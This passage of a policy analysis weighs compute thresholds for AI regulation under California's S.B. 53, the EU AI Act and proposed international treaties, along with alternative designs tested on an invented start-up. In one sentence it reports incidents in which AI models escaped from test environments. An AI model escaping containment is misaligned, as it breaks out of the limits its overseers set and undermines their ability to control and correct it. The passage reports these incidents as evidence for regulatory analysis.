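A new threshold could also be out of date before it took effect. Wiblin points out that a law passed in California in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. At MIRI's median rate of efficiency gains, a capability that needed 9 × 10^25 operations at the end of 2026 would need less than 10^25 by then, so even the lower threshold would already be too high to cover it. At the slowest of the main estimates, 3× a year, the lower threshold would cover that capability until about the end of 2028. Legislators could make the law take effect sooner by passing it as an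 urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds majority, or in a special session.

### The disclosures that would allow a proper test

Testing the 10^26 threshold would require the training compute of every large model that developers released or used internally in 2026, including those below the threshold. Two significant figures would be enough, provided every developer used the same counting rule and separately listed the compute for synthetic data, reinforcement learning and any teacher model. The European Commission already holds unpublished estimates for models above 10^25 on the EU market. Anthropic could start by naming the models that McCandlish meant and giving a figure for each.

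Researchers would also need to know which model was involved in each incident, what tools it had and which safeguards were on. The governor's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments, which might be enough for a rough estimate. Outsiders cannot currently make that estimate from state files because S.B. 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the act. The state could protect companies' secrets and still publish a table of incidents that gave each model's compute only as a range.

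Suppose such a table listed 30 incidents, 20 of them from models above 10^26. The threshold would have covered 67% of the incidents, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 81%. That interval would be too narrow if a handful of models caused all 30, since repeated failures by one model are not independent. The researchers would also need to know how much people used each model, including those with no incidents, because a model that runs ten times as many tasks has more chances to fail, whatever its training compute.

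As Wiblin and CalMatters describe them, the quarterly reports that California's agency recommends would show how a company divides its computing power among activities. They would not fill this gap, because testing the threshold requires a total for each model. Legislators could ask for both in the same report.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss, and lower values mean better predictions. If paired with each model's training compute, these figures would show how quickly OpenAI's methods are becoming more efficient, and therefore how quickly a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, but not which models are dangerous.

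That requires results from dangerous-capability evaluations of models on both sides of the threshold. S.B. 53's transparency reports already have to summarise a model's safety assessments, so adding its training compute would put both in one public document. But the law requires these reports only for models above 10^26. Unless developers volunteer the same information for smaller models, all the evidence will come from above the threshold, and researchers will be unable to count the dangerous models below it.

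## Setting a value that prohibits

California's law lets developers train any model, so a badly placed threshold only changes who has to file reports. Several proposed international agreements would forbid training above a set amount of compute. Regulators could then no longer use compute as a first filter and test the models above the threshold, because those models would not be trained. They would have to decide what to prohibit based on compute alone.

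A mistaken prohibition forfeits a harmless model's whole value, so the error-cost rule supports prohibition only against very large harms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forbidden model would have been worth $10 billion to its users and that a dangerous one would do $100 trillion of damage. The prohibition would then break even when one covered model in 10,000 is dangerous. If the worst outcome were a $450 million loss, the prohibition would lose more value than it saved even if every covered model were dangerous. Nobody could measure a rate of one in 10,000 from the few hundred large models that exist, so the case for a particular threshold has to rest mostly on judgement.

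### The proposed values

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four of them give compute values. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest. Its draft treaty, written by members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes one of the two highest values. The remaining two proposals that give values are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues) and *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues).

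| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence, registration or monitoring above | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100 chips, or 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
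| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Extra verification above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

Aguirre's ban at 10^20 FLOP/s applies to running a finished AI system, not to training one. His example only requires developers to register runs at 10^25 FLOP in a government database, although Koopmanschap and Barten class that threshold as licensing. The recurring permission in his example applies to computing clusters.

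Grok 4's training run, the largest known at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would be legal under the two highest values. It used 500 times as much compute as Scher and colleagues would allow.

### Who has to prove what

In the EU, a provider whose model is above 10^25 and who cannot justify an exemption has extra duties but can still sell the model. By contrast, under the draft treaty's definitions, anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an enforcer doesn't have to show that the model was dangerous or that the developer meant harm.

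Scher and colleagues would require something close to a licence for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Before training starts, the developer would have to give an international technical body access to all its code and data and estimate the total compute. Inspectors present at the facility from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the developer uses only training methods on an approved list.

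Aguirre proposes requirements that tighten in steps, depending on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. If a system is strong in two of the three, its developer must register before training and present a safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk of major harm stays below a permitted level. If the system is strong in all three, a national authority must approve a safety plan before training begins. A cap prohibits systems above 10^27 FLOP, whatever their safety case, until countries agree to lift it.

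The draft treaty also makes it easier to tighten a limit than to relax one. The head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if inaction would pose a security risk. After 30 days the change lapses unless the treaty's council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto there.

Under California's law, most of the evidence will come from models above the threshold, whereas under a prohibition most would come from models below it. The technical body would test models trained between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and could find that the limit was too high. It could learn that the limit was too low only from the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, which people could keep using.

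### The case for 10^24

Scher and colleagues write that their numbers "should still be treated only as guesses", but explain each one. They set the ban at about a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3, a model they considered near the state of the art in August 2025. They expected models below the limit to be safe with the methods of the time, and wanted a margin in case methods improved.

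That margin lasts only one year at the efficiency gain they use, 3× a year. By December 2026, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as one of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP using the methods of August 2025, roughly the compute behind DeepSeek's R1. A fixed compute threshold therefore cannot hold capability fixed, which is why the treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training. The efficiency gain doesn't show that 10^24 has become too high, because they never claimed that V3 or R1 was dangerous. They also worry about a sudden jump in efficiency like the transformer, which by one estimate cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

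The limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so nobody could stop people using them, but an enforcer could still prevent large modifications. DeepSeek's own figures give an idea of how strict the limit is. If post-training took 20% of R1's compute, it used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the limit. A modification that used 2% of V3's compute would need only 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would require approval but would not be banned, although additional training on that scale has produced large gains on narrow tasks. The limits apply to each run, and the treaty's definitions have no rule for adding up successive runs, so inspectors would have to notice a series of runs and refuse it.

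Scher and colleagues give two reasons for setting the monitoring line at 10^22 FLOP. Models trained with that much compute have so far appeared innocuous, and a hobbyist would not cross the line by accident, since reaching it takes 16 H100 chips about a week. The second reason applies less well to people who rent chips than to people who own them, because 2024 estimates put the computing cost of such a run at only about $7,000 to $10,000.

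Some of this argument rests on data. Compute estimates show where existing models lie, chip prices are public, and researchers have measured efficiency gains, though their results differ widely. No comparable data supports the decisive premise that danger begins somewhere above 10^24. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They conclude that a limit should err on the low side, because setting it too high could be catastrophic.

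### The case for 10^27

Aguirre offers 10^27 FLOP as an example of how a cap could work. Much of his argument is for having a hard cap at all. He says that rival countries can verify a limit only if it is unambiguous, and that compute is easier to count than capability. He also argues for stopping before a dangerous system exists, because a company that has paid for one will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others may steal or leak it.

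His cap also has a narrower purpose than the one at 10^24. He thinks a compute limit could probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence but, unless it were quite low, would be unlikely to stop human-level systems that could seriously disrupt society. For those systems, he relies on safety approvals and strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even without negligence. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before any system can automate AI research.

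Aguirre expects the cap to become outdated. He cites a finding that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If the most capable systems improved as fast, he says, a cap would not stay useful for long. At that rate, a given capability would need about a tenth as much compute after two and a half years. An international agency could lower the cap in response, or raise it if developers could prove their systems safe.

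The two values are also measured differently. Aguirre includes the compute of a teacher model in the total for its student. A student trained with 10^25 FLOP by a teacher that used 10^27 would therefore exceed his cap of 10^27 FLOP, whereas the European Commission would count only the 10^25. This makes his cap stricter than the same number would be under the usual way of counting.

### From speed to total

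An inspector cannot see from outside how many operations a run has used, but can count the chips in a building. This is why most of these proposals add a limit on speed. The conversion is:

time to reach a total = total ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Sixteen H100 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40% utilisation, would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which shortens these times to 7.3 days and two years. Their estimate is more useful for judging what a determined violator could do, because they count each 8-bit operation as a full operation. On either estimate, the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, but reaching the ban at 10^24 would be impractical.

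Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would have to declare their machines. Scher and colleagues would also treat chips as one cluster if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection. That rule and a further limit on total memory are meant to stop a developer from splitting a large run among many small clusters.

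A cluster that sustains 10^20 FLOP/s reaches 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the revoked US executive order used the same speed as its reporting threshold for clusters with networks faster than 100 gigabits a second. This threshold fitted poorly with the order's other threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because a cluster a tenth as fast could have reached 10^26 FLOP in the same 116 days without having to be reported under the cluster rule.

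Under Miotti and colleagues' speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, a developer would need more than three years at full speed to reach their total limit of 10^27 FLOP. The speed limit would therefore stop most large runs long before the total limit did. Aguirre's speed and total thresholds are better matched, because a cluster sustaining 10^18 FLOP/s reaches his registration threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 116 days.

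### The smallest run that anyone can detect

A ban at a lower compute threshold is harder to enforce because a violator needs fewer chips to break it. The table assumes that the violator is willing to train for a year, with the same H100 speed and 40% utilisation. The descriptions follow Koopmanschap and Barten, who use them for facilities of roughly these sizes.

| Ban at | H100 chips that reach it in a year | What the facility looks like |
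|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 80 | Fits in a 12-metre container, with no distinctive exterior |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 800 | Has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 80,000 | Visible to satellites unless someone hides it |

Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. In the one open analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a classifier detected every facility above 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Four is a small number, and intelligence agencies may do better. But even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if their operators deliberately hid them.

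Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They chose a limit of 16 partly because lower limits looked increasingly infeasible, though they acknowledge that safety might require eight. They would rely on sales records, inspections and whistleblowers to find small clusters. Chips that report their own use would help, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature.

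### Why the values differ a thousandfold

Aguirre and Scher et al. both believe that superintelligence could arrive within years and that nobody could control it. They disagree about how much more compute it would take to get from present models to that danger. Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and rely on liability and licences to manage models below the cap, including those trained with up to twice the compute of the largest known run. Scher et al. would ban training above 10^24 FLOP because they consider even much smaller new models too close to the danger. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today will need 10^24 in a little over six years. At 16× a year, it will take two and a half years.

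They also weigh the two errors differently. Scher and colleagues accept losing many useful models to reduce the chance of missing a fatal one. Aguirre sets a higher cap, which leaves companies more room, and relies more on regulators to manage what companies build. The calibration study, which nobody has yet done, could narrow the first disagreement. It could not settle this one, because testing models cannot establish how much benefit people should give up to avoid a small chance of extinction.

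### Harmless research below and above the line

The obvious objection to a low limit is that it would halt or delay work unrelated to superintelligence. The protein model xTrimoPGLM, at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, falls inside the band where Scher and colleagues would require written approval from two governments. That total would not trigger any requirement under either of the 10^27 proposals.

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty gives up benefits and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they say that existing models would stay in use, that runs below 10^22 would need no permission, and that the technical body could exempt safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24. They argue that a compute limit would fail without the wider ban on research into better training methods, because better methods would soon make small runs dangerous.

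The exemptions are a good answer for specialised models, provided officials grant them promptly. But the United States and China could each veto an exemption, so a dispute between them could block a harmless medical project in a third country. The exemptions are a weaker answer for general-purpose models. A university that wanted to train one with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have to show that it deserved an exemption, but no test can yet prove in advance that the model would be harmless.

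## Designs that depend less on one number

A fixed threshold goes out of date, and how legislators should correct it depends on what they want it to cover. They have to lower it as training methods improve to keep covering the same level of capability, but raise it as training runs grow to keep covering the same number of models. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 and assumes that training efficiency improves 3× a year and the largest runs grow 5× a year.

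| End of year | Threshold for constant capability | Threshold for a constant number of models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 15 |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 225 |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3,375 |

Leaving the threshold at 10^26 achieves neither aim. By the end of 2029, a model just below it would have 27 times the effective compute of a model just below it three years earlier, and many more models would be above it. The rising threshold reaches about 5 × 10^26, the size of the largest known training run, within a year.

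A single threshold cannot both rise and fall over time, so someone has to choose a goal. Erben and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers, but their own aim of finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models requires a rising threshold. A law could also use two thresholds, one for a light reporting duty that falls each year and one for a heavy testing duty that rises. The reporting duty would then cover a fast-growing number of models, which is practical only if each report takes little work.

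Several other designs rely less on a fixed count of operations. A hypothetical start-up, Dunmore, illustrates how they differ. Dunmore has $40 million in annual revenue and spends $150 million a year on AI research. It has trained one large model, partly on the outputs of a stronger model. The training used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both main legal thresholds. On general tests the model is about four months behind the best in the world, and it is as good as any at breaking into computer networks. Dunmore sells it in California and to 3,000 businesses in the EU.

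### Presumption and designation in the EU

In the EU, the legal test for systemic risk is capability, and compute only shifts the burden of proof. Under Article 51, suitable tests can show that a model has high-impact capabilities whatever its training compute. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel.

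Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission has to consider before it designates a model:

- the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as cost, training time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text and images
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use
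- its reach, with a presumption of high impact on the EU market at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Dunmore's 3,000 business customers are too few to trigger the presumption about reach, but its test results would count heavily. The annex gives the criteria no weights and sets no pass mark for the benchmarks, so the Commission would have to decide whether a model four months behind the best, with one dangerous skill, is "equivalent" to the most advanced ones.

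False positives are the easier error to correct, because the provider has a reason to ask for an exemption. It has to argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, in the wording Pinsent Masons quotes. Erben and colleagues expect this to be hard before training, when there is no model to test. The provider could still compare its planned model with existing ones, but it would probably have to accept the duties first and seek an exemption later.

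False negatives are harder to correct, because the Commission has to find the model. Providers must notify it of any model with high-impact capabilities, including one below 10^25, but they cannot easily know that they have such a model without official benchmarks, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted any. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), a legal news summary, describes the Commission as under-resourced for this work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and evaluation results.

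The Commission has one good way to find a model like Dunmore's, which is to request its technical documentation. Dunmore must already keep this documentation, including the model's training compute, because the model is above 10^23 FLOP. An unusually high score on a public benchmark would be reason enough to ask. This works for models on sale but helps little with a model that a company uses only internally. No designation below 10^25 FLOP seems to have become public by late 2026, so nobody knows how quickly the procedure would work.

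### A threshold that follows the largest training run

Erben and colleagues give one-tenth of the largest training run as an example of a frontier-relative threshold. The largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a larger run would raise it without a vote. No law in force uses such a formula, although the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also compares a model with the most advanced ones.

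A threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run has the advantage of a predictable workload, with about 14 to 16 new models covered each year in Kumar and Manning's forecast. Legislators still have to choose the fraction. One-hundredth would put the threshold at 5 × 10^24, just low enough to cover Dunmore. On the forecast's assumptions, it would also roughly double the number of new models covered each year, to about 29.

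Tying the law to one training run gives the company behind it influence over everyone else's duties. Suppose a leading developer announced a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and almost every model with a public compute estimate would fall below it, including dangerous ones. If the developer kept the run secret, the threshold would stay low and its smaller competitors would still have to comply. Erben and colleagues warn about such strategic disclosure and about the uncertainty developers would face when planning a model months ahead.

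One proposed remedy is to base the threshold on the growth trend across many frontier models, so that it doesn't depend on a single announcement. The threshold would then depend on the trend continuing. Fivefold yearly growth from Grok-3 in February 2025 would imply a largest run of about 8 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. A threshold at one-tenth of that would be 8 × 10^26 FLOP, higher than any known run. A regulator would do better to calculate the threshold from confidential reports, as the European Commission could for models on the EU market. The regulator could also keep supervising any model that was above the threshold at release, even if a competitor's larger run later raised the threshold.

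None of this helps with Dunmore, which trained its model with one-tenth of the compute used at the frontier. Its model is capable because of how it was trained, and a frontier-relative threshold depends only on how much compute other companies use.

### Effective compute as a legal unit

A threshold in effective compute would adjust for better training methods, much as governments adjust tax bands for inflation. The law would set the threshold in FLOP at, say, 2023 training efficiency, and the regulator would publish a conversion factor every year. Companies have used effective compute more than legislators have. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its 2023 safety framework, called for new evaluations after each fourfold increase in a model's effective compute.

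Whether this design covers Dunmore depends on the conversion factor. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP at the efficiency of late 2023, three years earlier:

| Assumed efficiency gain | Conversion factor after three years | Dunmore's effective compute | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× a year (Gundlach and colleagues) | 9.3 | 5.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 3× a year (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 27 | 1.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
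| 6× a year (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 216 | 1.3 × 10^27 | Yes |

Dunmore's lawyers would therefore argue about which research paper the regulator should have used. Erben and colleagues consider experiments on efficiency at frontier scale too expensive for most researchers, and suggest that enforcement authorities pay for targeted ablation studies, in which researchers remove one innovation at a time and measure how much performance falls. Such studies could narrow the range, though only large ones would show how the gains change with scale.

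Even an accurate average conversion factor would fit Dunmore badly, because its model is much better than its compute suggests. The regulator could give Dunmore its own factor only by measuring how well the model performs and then estimating how much compute older methods would have needed to match it. That measurement is already a direct test of capability, and converting it into FLOP would only add error.

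Unlike a capability test result, effective compute can be estimated before training. A developer can run small experiments, compare its methods with a reference model and project the result to the planned size. This makes the measure useful inside a company, where staff can see the experiments and have less reason to dispute them. In a law, a published average would be the same for everyone, but it would still commit the regulator to the falling threshold in the first table. At 3× a year, 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms is equivalent to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2026, and the number of covered models would grow quickly.

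### Rules that look at the developer

An entity-based threshold applies to a company because of its size or spending, and its duties can cover everything the company does with AI. California's safety-framework duty combines a compute threshold with a $500 million revenue test. Supporters of a purer entity-based threshold have suggested setting it at $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development.

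If rules apply to companies rather than to individual models, regulators no longer have to decide what counts as one model or whose compute went into it. A company cannot escape the rules by splitting a training run, distilling a larger model or moving compute from training to use. In their proposal for outside audits, Brundage and colleagues also argue that risk comes from a company's AI systems, hardware and management together, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. An auditor who looked at one model at a time could miss weak security or dangerous internal use.

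Revenue on its own is a poor measure, since a supermarket chain can pass $500 million without training any AI, and a well-funded laboratory can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. Research spending avoids both problems, but only if the law defines which salaries, chips and cloud bills count as AI research. Neither figure comes from evidence about danger, and both mostly measure how easily a company can bear the cost of complying. A $2 million review, the invented figure used earlier, would take 0.4% of a $500 million revenue but 5% of Dunmore's.

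Dunmore falls outside both tests. At late-2026 prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs perhaps $30 million to $50 million in computing, so Dunmore could pay for three a year with a research budget far below $1 billion. Critics of entity-based rules can fairly say that a stolen or misused model does the same damage no matter who trained it.

Supporters can answer, as defenders of high compute thresholds do, that new dangers will usually appear first at the companies that spend the most. That is enough for a rule meant to give early warning, but a rule meant to prevent attacks would still miss smaller companies whose models pose the same dangers later.

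### Rules that test what the model can do

The remaining designs measure capability itself. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues defined frontier AI, for the purpose of deciding which systems need audits, as general-purpose AI that performs "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". The definition contains no compute figure. To apply it, a regulator would place models on a common performance scale and find when any model first reached a given score. If that was less than a year ago, every model with that score is at the frontier. Dunmore's model qualifies because it is four months behind.

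The definition translates roughly into compute. If each year the largest runs grow fivefold and efficiency triples, a developer with current methods can match last year's best model with one-fifteenth of the compute of today's largest run. That is currently 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the one-tenth that Erben and colleagues mention. If the largest runs have stopped growing, the figure is one-third, or 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The definition adjusts to either case, and also to a company like Dunmore that does much better than expected from its compute.

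This design leaves the regulator to choose the performance scale. If the scale averages many tests, a model with one dangerous skill could score no higher than the leading models of two years earlier. The length of the delay is a judgement too, since nothing in particular happens to a model after 12 months. A dangerous model also stops being "frontier" a year after better ones appear, although it has not become any safer. One could argue that by then the regulator has examined the first models with that skill and defenders have had time to prepare. That argument is reasonable for a skill that defenders can counter, such as finding software flaws they can repair, but weaker for help with biological weapons.

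The US government has chosen an absolute test for a single danger, the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for benchmarking those capabilities and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

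The process for covered models is voluntary, and the order cannot be read as authorising any mandatory licence or approval. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and they can help choose those partners. Dunmore's model would probably qualify because it matches the best models at the skill the benchmark measures, but Dunmore would not have to ask the government to assess it.

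This is the only design here that starts from a specific danger. An absolute pass mark would also hold capability constant without anyone estimating efficiency gains. However, the order does not cover biological risks. It also lets officials alone set the pass mark, and secrecy makes their choice hard to check. Outside researchers cannot calculate how many dangerous models the benchmark misses if they see neither the tasks nor the results. The order does let officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". There is a good reason for secrecy, since developers could train on published tasks and attackers could learn from them. Independent scientists with security clearance could check the benchmark's error rate without publishing the tasks.

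A regulator that wants notice of a large training run before it begins still needs a compute figure, because no one can test a model's capabilities before training starts.

### Which designs cover Dunmore

| Design | Value applied | Dunmore | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, California | 10^26 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 | Not covered |
| Fixed threshold, EU presumption | 10^25 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 | Not covered |
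| EU designation | Capabilities or impact equivalent to the most advanced models | Four months behind | Covered if the Commission finds the model and acts |
| Frontier-relative | One-tenth of the largest known run, 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 | Not covered |
| Effective compute | 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms | 5.6 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^27 | Depends on the conversion factor |
| Revenue | $500 million a year | $40 million | Not covered |
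| Research spending | $1 billion a year | $150 million | Not covered |
| Delay behind the best models | 12 months | Four months | Covered |
| US classified cyber benchmark | Secret | Equal to the best | Probably covered, if Dunmore volunteers |

Only designs that measure performance reliably detect Dunmore, because the company in the example is highly capable but small in every other respect. Dunmore is invented, so it cannot show how many real companies are like it. If there are none, the other designs lose nothing by missing it, and they cost less to run.

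Legislators can also combine tests, and the results depend on whether a model must meet one test or both. Suppose each of two tests misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly covers 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. A law that applies when a model meets *either* test misses 9% of dangerous models and covers 19% of harmless ones. A law that requires a model to meet *both* misses 51% and covers 1%. California's safety-framework duty requires both high compute and high revenue, so it will tend to miss more than either test alone. The EU's system can cover a model by either presumption or designation. Real tests are correlated, since companies with large revenues also do the largest training runs, so combining them changes the results less than these figures suggest.

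### Who can revise a threshold, and how quickly

Most of these designs still contain a number that will need changing. The European Commission has the broadest formal power to change a compute threshold. Under Article 51(3), it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the EU's governments, do not have to approve the act, but they have three months to object and can extend that by another three.

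The article lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as developments that might justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper computing makes large runs more common and is usually a reason to raise it. The phrase "state of the art" suggests that the Commission should raise the threshold as the leading models use more compute, but the Act does not explicitly require this.

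For almost two years, the Commission has had requests to use the power. In January 2025, according to the news service MLex, France asked it to update the threshold and the other criteria before the duties began that August. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported in July that France and Germany wanted a higher value to ease the burden on local firms. He also reported that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already had such a mechanism, but they may have wanted a quicker one. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025.

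By February 2026, the Commission had made its review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and given lower priority to the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relays an MLex report on an internal note. If the Commission follows that order, it will revise the threshold before it improves the criteria meant to correct for cases the threshold misclassifies. The official text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, although legislators had just amended other parts of the Act. No proposal for a new value appears to have been published by early December.

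California's Department of Technology must review S.B. 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the Legislature. It must consider whether "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier, and whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them. Any change would need a bill, which would normally not take effect until January 2028. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a threshold that was right when first recommended would by then be three times too high for the same capability.

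If a delegated act took six months, efficiency would improve by a factor of only 1.7 in the meantime. Without the power to adopt delegated acts, the EU would have to amend the Act itself. The original took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to adoption, long enough for efficiency to improve about 30-fold at the same rate, though amending one number should be much faster. Executive action is quicker still. The NSA's director could presumably change the classified threshold without asking Congress, but a new president can also revoke an executive order in a day, as happened to the 2023 order and its 10^26 threshold.

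Erben and colleagues give the most detailed advice on how to use a power to revise the threshold, in a study published in early October 2025 (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). They recommend reviews twice a year and tentatively favour a permanent expert body to follow developments between reviews. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much capability has improved and what is known about efficiency. A threshold meant to last six months would have to allow for training runs to double in size. Because a run takes two to six months, they also recommend publishing a non-binding forecast of future thresholds. They would add an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs and perhaps a minimum interval between ordinary changes.

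Their procedure would tend to push the threshold upwards. Under it, the regulator should raise the threshold if evaluations of covered models keep finding little risk. Nobody would test the models below the threshold as systematically, so evidence for lowering it would appear much more slowly. Erben and colleagues treat lowering it as a last resort anyway, because that could bring in many old models. They would rely on other rules as capabilities spread. The procedure suits their aim but would be wrong for a regulator who wanted to cover every model that could help with an attack.

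Their specific recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 also looks weaker than it did in 2025. They argued that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and their forecasts of how many it would cover by August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They saw no sign that developers were improving existing models with little extra compute, but GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than its predecessor, was an early sign of this. If McCandlish's account of Anthropic's 2026 models is right, a threshold of 10^26 would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from some of the most advanced models on the market, and the Commission would have had to designate them individually.

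The advice to hold reviews twice a year has held up better, because such reviews would have revealed these changes soon after they happened. The Commission would have finished two reviews between October 2025 and October 2026.
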